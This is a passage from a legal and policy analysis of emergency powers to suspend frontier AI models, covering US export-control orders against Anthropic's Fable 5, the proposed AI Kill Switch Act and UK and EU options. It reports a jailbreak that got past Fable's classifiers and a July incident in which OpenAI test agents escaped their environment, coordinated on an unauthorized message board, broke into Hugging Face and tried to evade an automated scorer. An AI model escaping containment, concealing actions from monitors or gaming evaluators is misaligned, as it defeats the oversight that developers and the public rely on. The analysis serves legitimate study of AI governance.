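Narrow drafting can leave out a power the government later needs. Congress named so many powers in IEEPA that the majority took the absence of the disputed one as evidence that Congress had not granted it. A court would read a statute that authorizes officials only to "suspend deployment" the same way if a minister used it to cut off a company's computing power. The drafter therefore has to list every measure that might be needed, including unpleasant ones, and attach a limit to each. The limits help the government in court, because Roberts looked for caps and procedures as signs that Congress meant to delegate.

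Changing the definition of "frontier model" by ordinary rulemaking could take an agency up to eight months, not counting drafting, and in that time METR's time horizon would more than quadruple at its recent pace. Mark and Scher's figures allow up to 90 days for White House review of the proposal, 30 to 60 days for public comment and up to 90 more for a second review. Congress can exempt the agency from most of these steps, and in a standby statute it should do so expressly, because courts construe the "good cause" exception for emergencies narrowly.

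### The free-speech objection

An explicit statute can still violate the First Amendment. A shutdown order stops a system that produces text, and American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, meaning government orders that prevent speech before it happens. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, it lost because it could not show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 it persuaded a district court to block a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the case became moot when a newspaper printed similar material.

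The objection's reach depends on what counts as speech. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model. They think weights would probably not qualify, because nobody uses billions of numbers to communicate an idea. They draw on litigation over an encryption program called Snuffle, in which an appeals court distinguished source code that people read from object code that only machines use. That decision is not binding today, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether software is speech. If they are right about weights, an order against publishing them is easier to defend than an order against a chatbot. That would help the government act before weights are published, which matters because publication is irreversible.

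Courts tolerate licensing systems that affect speech if the standards are clear, the decision is prompt, a judge can review it, and the government carries the burden of proof. A standby power can meet all four conditions. The invented Act lacks only a provision placing the burden of proof on the government, which its drafters should add.

The choice of trigger matters more, because a power that depends on whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen depends on the content of what the model writes. A court would then probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and to restrict no more speech than necessary. Preventing biological attacks is surely a compelling interest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court even let the government forbid teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without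 proof that an attack was imminent. Necessity would be harder to show, because withdrawing a whole model also stops millions of harmless conversations. An official would likely lose without first trying to block only the dangerous answers or showing why that would fail.

A trigger based on conduct, such as agents escaping their test environment, has little to do with speech, so it should face a more lenient legal test. Mark and Scher worried in 2025 that judges might find loss of control too speculative. The break-in at Hugging Face has made that finding less likely.

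### Britain and the European Union

Britain has no equivalent of the nondelegation doctrine. Parliament may give ministers as much power as it likes, and judges ask only whether a minister has stayed within that power. Judges have also had to decide what happens when a minister does not want to use a dormant law.

The Criminal Justice Act 1988 set out a compensation scheme for victims of violent crime, to begin on a day chosen by the Home Secretary, but he never chose one. In 1993 the government announced that it would not bring the scheme into force and would instead use the Crown's residual non-statutory powers to introduce a cheaper one. The Fire Brigades Union and other unions, whose members risked injury at work, sued. In 1995 the House of Lords ruled for them by three votes to two. The Home Secretary was free to delay, and no court would order him to start the scheme on a particular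 date. But he had a continuing duty to consider whether to start it, and he could not abandon it and set up an incompatible scheme in its place.

If courts applied the same reasoning to a power over AI, a technology minister could leave it unused for decades, as ministers have done with the Easter Act, but could not safely promise developers, in return for voluntary commitments, never to use it. If Parliament wants to require the minister to use the power, it must write that duty into the Act. Congress did so in 1890, when it made suspension the President's duty once he was satisfied that the condition held.

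Under the EU's treaties, a law can allow the European Commission to supplement or amend its non-essential parts through delegated acts. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission may change that figure by delegated act. Parliament or the Council of member states then has three months to object, extendable by another three. The Commission could not create a power of suspension this way, because such a power is an essential element and belongs in the law itself.

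Implementing acts apply a law uniformly across the member states. The Commission usually adopts them, supervised by a committee of national representatives. In specific cases the law assigns this power to the Council, which is how the EU activated temporary protection for people fleeing Ukraine in 2022. If the underlying law allows it, the Commission can also adopt an urgent implementing act that applies at once. The Commission must submit the act to the committee within 14 days, and the act normally lapses within six months. Under the stricter of the two committee procedures, the Commission must repeal the act immediately if the committee's opinion is negative. European drafters can therefore use this form for a standby order, since it already provides for review and expiry, and need only add the trigger and the measures.

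### Whether California could hold the power

Perez finds that American state laws on AI require reporting, assessment or disclosure and give nobody the power to halt a system. The federal nondelegation doctrine would not prevent a state from going further, because it applies to Congress. State constitutions have their own versions, and some are stricter. In October 2020 Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 emergency law that the governor had used against the pandemic, partly because the law set no time limit and required little more than that her orders be reasonable and necessary. California's courts are more permissive, asking whether the legislature settled the basic policy and provided safeguards.

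Congress is the larger threat, because a valid federal law overrides a state one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for proposed federal legislation to displace them. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute on its own, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

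Challengers would probably argue that California was regulating the whole country. The Supreme Court was unsympathetic to this argument in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the farms were in other states. An order that withdraws a model from users in California would resemble the pork law. But if the developer could not separate Californians from everyone else, it might have to withdraw the model everywhere, which would make the challengers' argument much stronger. California has an advantage over most states because several leading developers have their headquarters there, and the state can regulate what they do on its territory. Its order would still need an exception for federal agencies, because a state may not control how the federal government runs its operations.

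## General powers that already reach AI, and their use in June 2026

No American legislature has given an official the power to switch off an AI model, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to the same effect. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within five hours Anthropic had taken both offline for everyone. This was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

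### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic had released the models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June. They were the same underlying system with different safeguards. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, so only a small group of trusted organizations could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous.

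Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got around its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a White House call about something else, and officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies phoned officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Trust was already low. Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for Mythos, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

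Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic received. A source at the company told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and cited a "national security threat" without giving details. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Digital Today, a Korean outlet relaying a Politico report, said Anthropic had 24 hours to take the models down voluntarily. On either account, Anthropic declined, and a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m.

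The letter required Anthropic to obtain an individual license before it exported the models or gave any foreign national access to them, "until further notice". It threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, unless they were lawful permanent residents. It took effect immediately, and the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had ended everyone's access to the models.

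### The evidence and the objections

That evening Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt practically every new frontier release.

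Anthropic's later tests supported the first part of this. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was not a neutral tester, but outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

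The administration's defenders thought the danger was much greater. David Sacks, an adviser to the President, wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An official told Axios that other companies' models were not comparable threats because they fell below the bar set by Mythos. That argument has some merit, because a trivial first demonstration on a very capable model could be followed by worse ones. Anthropic answered that this technique enabled only routine defensive work.

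Outsiders could not settle the matter because the government published no analysis. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to S&P Global (2026). The reason for the order was weakness in Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic reports that the Center's researchers tested both the original and improved versions and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

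### How access came back

The Commerce Department began restoring access on 26 June with a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies named in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed off the market until 1 July, when it returned worldwide after the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

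Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Users paid for it with more false alarms during ordinary coding. The company also made four commitments:

- to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks
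- to supply staff and computing power for joint research
- to work with rivals on a shared voluntary standard

The classifier addressed the fault that had supposedly caused the shutdown, but the commitments go well beyond that fault and mostly concern models that did not yet exist. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a financial reason to avoid open hostility with the administration. Because the letter set no conditions for lifting the controls, officials could keep negotiating for as long as Anthropic needed its product back.

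### The order against the six parts

The enabling law was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its regulations let Kessler's Bureau of Industry and Security send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a license for certain transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without public rulemaking. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the Bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In effect, this is a standby power that an official can activate against one company at a time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes this order as unprecedented in breadth, although the tool was familiar.

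The regulation lets the Bureau demand a license when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will use an item for military intelligence in one of a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The letter identified no such use, and it applied to foreigners from every country. Nobody outside the government could therefore see whether the facts met the legal condition. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), they asked what the factual basis was, who had done the technical evaluation and whether the department had held other models to the same standard.

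It was clear enough who could activate the power, but few people had to agree to its use. Kessler testified that an "is informed" letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, although those departments review applications for export licenses. The government could therefore require a license with fewer sign-offs than it would normally need to grant one. The four lawmakers also asked whether the Commerce Department had skipped an interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies.

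Review of the order was weak. The Act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agencies, so challengers can argue only that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their authority. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, before any court had ruled. Congress could ask questions but had no vote. The order had no expiry date or criteria for lifting it, and would have lasted until the Bureau sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

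### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

The measure formally left American citizens free to use both models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. But Anthropic faced penalties for any mistake and had no time to build a nationality check, so it had little choice but to shut the service down. A few days' notice might have prevented the shutdown, as might a readiness duty that required developers to be able to restrict a model in stages.

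The measure was also poorly suited to the danger. The alleged problem was a single function, and Anthropic could already divert risky requests to a weaker model. But an export rule controls who receives an item, and Commerce applied it to the models as a whole. Rozenshtein observes that it even barred some of the engineers best placed to repair the safeguards.

The shutdown was therefore partly an accident, and officials cannot count on it happening again. If developers learn to verify nationality, an identical letter would leave a model available to every American, including criminals. A ban on foreign users would also be of almost no use if a model were acting against its operators' intentions.

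### Whether a chat is an export

The government never published the letter, but Bloomberg printed a copy on 16 June, so lawyers could examine its legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the central difficulty. Under the regulations, an American company "exports" technology to a foreigner inside the United States when it releases the technology or its source code to that person. But someone who chats with Fable sees only the answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers.

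The Bureau's past practice weakens its case. In 2016 it explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The regulations also exclude object code from this kind of export, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it. Commerce could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on huge numbers of its answers, a technique called distillation, but that is also a laborious reconstruction, like recovering source code from object code. The regulations also exempt widely disseminated software, which might cover Fable.

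Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might count as technology. That could justify controlling some answers, but a ban on all foreign access is harder to justify unless the company's filters don't work. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

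The order is legally doubtful as a control on conversation, though it would have been fairly safe in court as a control on model weights. Charlie Bullock, one of the two lawyers behind "radical optionality", told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". The tariff ruling would not have helped the government either.

### What Executive Order 14,409 does and declines to do

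Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on the same subject. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. A separate clearinghouse coordinates efforts to find and fix software flaws.

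The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Developers may choose not to participate, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this could leave gaps in coverage. The order also provides no new funding and gives no one the authority to halt a model.

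The same administration demanded a license ten days later. The demand was legally compatible with the disclaimer, because the disclaimer covers only that one section and another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have. In practice, the letter made the voluntary framework much less voluntary. Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), although the framework was not due until August. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

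OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that same month at the government's request. Perez describes the company as complying under protest, but there was no order for it to challenge. One person familiar with the June events told Axios that the outcome was "a de-facto licensing regime."

### Other powers on the books

Export control is only one of several general powers that an official could turn on an AI company.

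| Power | What it permits | Who activates it | Use on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Putting government orders first, allocating scarce goods, demanding information from industry | The President, or departments acting for him | Reporting duties for developers, 2023 to January 2025 |
| Emergency economic powers (IEEPA) | Blocking transactions that involve a foreign interest | The President, after declaring an emergency | Limits on US investment in Chinese AI, ordered in 2023 |
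| Communications Act, section 706 | Closing or taking over radio stations in an emergency, and wire facilities in war or under threat of war | The President, by proclamation | None |
| Supply-chain designation | Keeping a supplier's products out of military work | The Secretary of Defense | Anthropic, 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Making a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | The European Commission | None announced |

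In an October 2023 order, Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act's information powers to make AI developers report on their largest training runs and safety tests. Donald Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office. A President might also use the Act to claim computing power for urgent security repairs, but it is much less suited to stopping a model, as Mark and Scher argue. Most of the Act's authorities expire unless Congress renews them.

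IEEPA's power to prohibit transactions looks stronger, and the Treasury has used it to bar some cloud services to Russia. But unlike the export-control statute, IEEPA has since 1988 barred the President from using it to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, this makes IEEPA an even shakier basis for the June order. Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a speech on 2 December, but the declaration had no legal effect because only the President can make one (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*).

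Section 706 dates from 1934 and is the bluntest of these powers. If a court accepted that a data center is a facility for wire communication, the President could close it, but only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Closing it would shut down every other service in the building, and the company running the AI model could move it to a data center abroad.

The Pentagon's supply-chain designation bars the military from using a supplier's products, and bars defense contractors from using them on Pentagon contracts, but it does not stop other uses of a model. Anthropic became the first American company to receive one in early 2026, after it insisted on contract terms against autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In August a federal court in California held that a parallel designation, under a different statute, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But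 in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Both court decisions came months after the designation, whereas the June order lasted less than three weeks.

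Article 93 comes closest to a purpose-built power. Among the forty instruments he surveyed, Perez found no other binding stop provision that applies to a general-purpose model itself. A provider that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first open a structured dialogue with the provider and make the provider's promises binding, which is roughly what Lutnick and Anthropic improvised in June. The article's drawbacks are that it requires little more than that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", sets no expiry date, and covers only the European market. It began to apply only in August 2026, so the Commission could not have used it on Fable in June.

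### Are the existing powers enough?

The best argument for relying on existing law is that it worked quickly. Little more than a day passed between Jassy's call and the shutdown. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out an export attorney's view that the system worked as designed, with officials stopping a possible leak first and arguing about the technical merits later. The shutdown also did limited harm, since both models came back within three weeks, one with better protection against the technique. Kessler told Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

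This argument is strongest if the jailbreak was dangerous. Under the hypothetical Model Suspension Act, with its trigger extended to cyberattacks, the testing institute would have had to certify that Fable gave attackers substantial help. It could not have certified this on Anthropic's evidence, so the model would have stayed online. The certification requirement would have worked as intended if Moussouris's account is right, but caused a dangerous delay if Sacks's is. The public evidence favors Moussouris's account, though the government may have information it has not disclosed.

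Even so, speed is a reason to have some standby power but only a weak reason to choose export law, because a dedicated statute can also let an official act the same evening, as the invented one does. Using export law mainly spared the government from having to give reasons, to the disadvantage of other companies. They still cannot tell how capable a model must be, or how serious a jailbreak, before the government sends a letter. They also cannot easily rule out that Anthropic's quarrels with the administration played a part.

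Anthropic wants a statute. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism. Sacks has long accused the company of seeking regulation for its own advantage, so its support alone is weak evidence that a statute is needed. But Rozenshtein, who thinks the order had a plausible legal basis, also concludes that Congress must set standards and a process if Washington intends to switch models on and off.

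Such a statute would not be enough if the older powers stayed as they are. An official who could either wait for a certificate from independent testers or send an "is informed" letter the same afternoon would often send the letter. Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to suspend a model's general release, and limit export control to cases that really concern foreign access.

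## Emergency powers proposed for AI

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would create a dedicated procedure for stopping AI systems but would not change export-control law. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down one of its most powerful systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July.

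The sponsors' draft dates from 13 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as introduced and gives the same coverage thresholds, reporting deadline, penalties and exclusion for structured testing, so the two versions probably differ little on those points.

### Which companies the bill would cover

The draft applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at current American cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer it to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or similar means. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

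The revenue test spares small firms, but it uses the previous year's revenue. If a startup released its first frontier model in January 2028 and earned $2 billion from it by December, the Secretary could not give it an order until January 2029. A company that lets anyone download its weights for free might never be covered, because it may earn little from the model and a download is not obviously a "hosted service".

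The $100 million threshold, which also appeared in California's vetoed SB 1047, could become obsolete if training gets cheaper. The draft therefore requires the Secretary to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, taking into account what the systems can do and how companies release their weights. The 90-day deadline is optimistic, because ordinary rulemaking can take eight months, according to Mark and Scher, and the draft contains no exemption from the usual steps.

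### What companies would have to be able to do

The bill would create a readiness duty. Rules also due within 90 days would require every covered company to be able to stop its model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. The ability to suspend a pattern of use is probably the most valuable of these, because a developer that can isolate one risky kind of request has a better chance of keeping the rest of its service running than Anthropic had in June. However, a pattern of use would not reveal anyone's nationality.

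*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says that developers would also have to be able to "throttle" their systems, but the draft bill only requires the Secretary to consider mandating this. The Secretary must also consider requiring other measures, such as disabling a single capability and moving users to a backup or an earlier version, and must consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

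The draft does not require anyone to test the shutdown mechanism before an emergency. The Secretary could require drills by rule, but until then a company could comply with a mechanism it has never used on a live system. The department has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, so companies may have to build the mechanism three months before those standards are available.

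### What would count as an incident

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
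- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Examples of the last kind include a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission or gains unauthorized access to its own weights.

Only the clause on deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm. An office assistant that deletes a log entry to hide a mistake from a monitor has concealed an action. A coding agent that rewrites its permission settings to finish a job faster has arguably produced a loss-of-control scenario. Neither event would justify taking a product away from millions of people, and the only safeguard in the draft against such an order is the requirement that it be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident".

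The trigger is much stricter about timing. If testers discover that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the Secretary has no power to act until an incident follows. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government step in when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The draft uses the words "credible risk" in the passage on graduated measures that companies might have to prepare, but not in the clause on government orders.

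The sponsors also wrote that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the break-in at Hugging Face and the discovery of a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5. On the public evidence, the bill would not have covered the jailbreak. A model that someone tricks into writing attack code is being misused, not pursuing a goal of its own, and nobody reported deaths or $100 million in damage. Anyone who thinks the June order was unjustified will count this in the bill's favor, but an official who took the danger as seriously as David Sacks did could still use export law.

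### The order and the appeal

The Secretary would act through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither of them could block an order. The draft does not require a certificate from independent testers, set a standard of evidence, or oblige the Secretary to give the company reasons.

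An order "may include" any of the four actions that companies must be able to carry out, which also allows milder steps, such as slowing a system down. The phrase might also allow an order to stop a training run, but after the tariff ruling, a government lawyer would be unwise to count on courts reading that power into general language.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (recorded data on how the system behaved), warn users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The department then checks compliance by audit or inspection. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the report has no deadline and Congress does not vote on the order.

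If the Secretary signs an order at noon on a Monday, the company has until noon on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the company asks at the last minute, the Secretary has until noon the following Monday to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington for review. The draft does not make it wait for the Secretary's reply first, but the court has no obligation to rule quickly. The official who signed the order therefore controls the only fast appeal. A hospital that depends on the model cannot use either route, because only the company may petition.

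After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the Secretary can fine a company up to $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so even the smaller maximum fine would exceed that revenue. A company with $60 billion a year in revenue earns about $164 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay than to obey. The Secretary can ask the Attorney General to sue such a company, and a court order would probably be more effective than the fine.

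The draft makes a surprisingly generous exception for technical defects, which do not count as violations if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them. The exception applies to the whole section, including the emergency orders. A company whose off switch fails during an emergency could therefore argue that it has 30 days to repair it before it owes anything.

The draft sets no expiry date for orders, no sunset clause for the power itself, and no conditions for lifting an order. A developer that repairs its model on day 61 will have missed the deadline for going to court and will have no formal way to apply for release. It would have to persuade the Secretary, much as Anthropic had to persuade the Commerce Department in June.

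### Whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual restrictions reduced. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026), the models escaped through an unknown flaw in an internal package proxy, a server that handles software downloads. They then gained access to a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several of its service credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or software.

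Perez draws on OpenAI's technical report and a study by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up without permission. Those that joined the attack seemed mostly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so copying the test answers was probably not their main aim. These later findings replaced early accounts of a single system that broke in to steal the answers.

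The 13 July draft of the bill predates by three days Hugging Face's public disclosure of the break-in that people often assume prompted it. OpenAI publicly identified its models' involvement only on 21 July, and the sponsors used the case as their leading example when they introduced the bill on 23 July.

The break-in is a poor example because the bill might not cover it. All four kinds of incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Developers need an exclusion like this because otherwise any test that provoked bad behavior could expose them to a shutdown order. OpenAI said the break-in "occurred during an internal evaluation", which would be its best defense.

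The government could reasonably respond that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents breaking into another company's computers have left that environment. But the draft does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that its test continued after the agents escaped. The government's reading fits the purpose of the exclusion better, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test. A judge who focused on the literal wording could still side with OpenAI.

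The government would also have to say what kind of incident this was. Nobody died, and no public account puts the damage near $100 million. A loss-of-control scenario fits best, although OpenAI might reply that it had told the models to hack and only the target was unintended. The agents also tried to evade the automated scorer, which could count as concealment if a scorer is a "monitoring mechanism", another term the draft does not define.

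It is also unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models. The sponsors named the escaped model as GPT-5.6 Sol, but Broadband Breakfast relays a report that the test involved an unreleased model. It reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. The draft is less clear, because it defines the covered technology by development cost alone and makes an offer to third parties part of the definition of a covered company. OpenAI sells other large models, so it probably qualifies as a covered company, and an expensive unreleased model could then qualify as its covered technology. A drafter could settle this by adding the words "whether or not released".

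Even if the break-in qualified, an order would have come too late to stop it. Hugging Face had already ended the intrusion by the time OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The draft gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so counting from 21 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 5 August. An order could still have stopped OpenAI from running the same agents again before it had repaired its test environment.

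The sponsors could fix most of this by adding one sentence that ends the testing exclusion as soon as a system reaches people or computers outside the test. They could also require companies to report such an escape within hours. Developers could still provoke dangerous behavior in a sealed environment, which is the best place to discover it.

### The bill's prospects and its rivals

In late November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. Otherwise it lapses in early January 2027 and he must reintroduce it. He would then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-ranking post on 18 November and their party will control both chambers. President Trump has threatened to veto Democratic legislation, although AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties cooperate (Giella,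 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

In September John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to pass a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, but the Senate blocked it. The bill would have required developers to install a way for humans to shut down their systems in an emergency. Two House members, one from each party, have proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for identifying AI agents, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access. The guidelines could help someone stop a single agent without affecting the model behind it.

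*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft in which Senate negotiators went further. The draft combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies, and would have overridden state AI laws. Lieu accepts federal preemption in principle but wants federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the debate over kill switches is misconceived. He argues that AI systems cannot yet take over computers by themselves and resist shutdown, so lawmakers should require monitoring instead. The July break-in supports part of his argument, since Hugging Face did stop the agents. But Hugging Face could defend only its own systems. It did not know where the attack came from and could not have switched the agents off at their source. Monitoring would have helped OpenAI notice sooner,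 but somebody would still have needed a working way to stop the agents. The case therefore supports requiring both monitoring and a kill switch.

### A British power over data centers

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a proposed change to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the Secretary of State, as a last resort, direct data centers in the United Kingdom to shut down during an AI security or operational emergency. The campaign group prepared the amendment with Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative member of Parliament. More than ten members from several parties support it, far short of a majority, and amendments from ordinary members rarely become law unless the government adopts them.

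A power over data centers has one large advantage over the American bill, because it does not depend on the developer's cooperation, or even on knowing who the developer is. If criminals ran a copy of an open-weight model on rented machines in Slough, an order to the data center would stop that copy, even though an order to the model's creator would have no effect.

Like a closure under section 706 of the Communications Act, though, the order would also stop every other service in the building. A narrower order could require the operator to disconnect particular customers or racks of machines, if the operator can identify them. That would require a separate readiness duty for operators to keep an up-to-date record of which essential services run where.

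The power would also apply only within Britain. Shutting down every data center in the country would not stop someone in Leeds from using a model that runs in Virginia. Sobel has argued that Britain is not sovereign without an AI kill switch, but this amendment would give the country control only over machines in Britain, not over the foreign models that many British organizations depend on.

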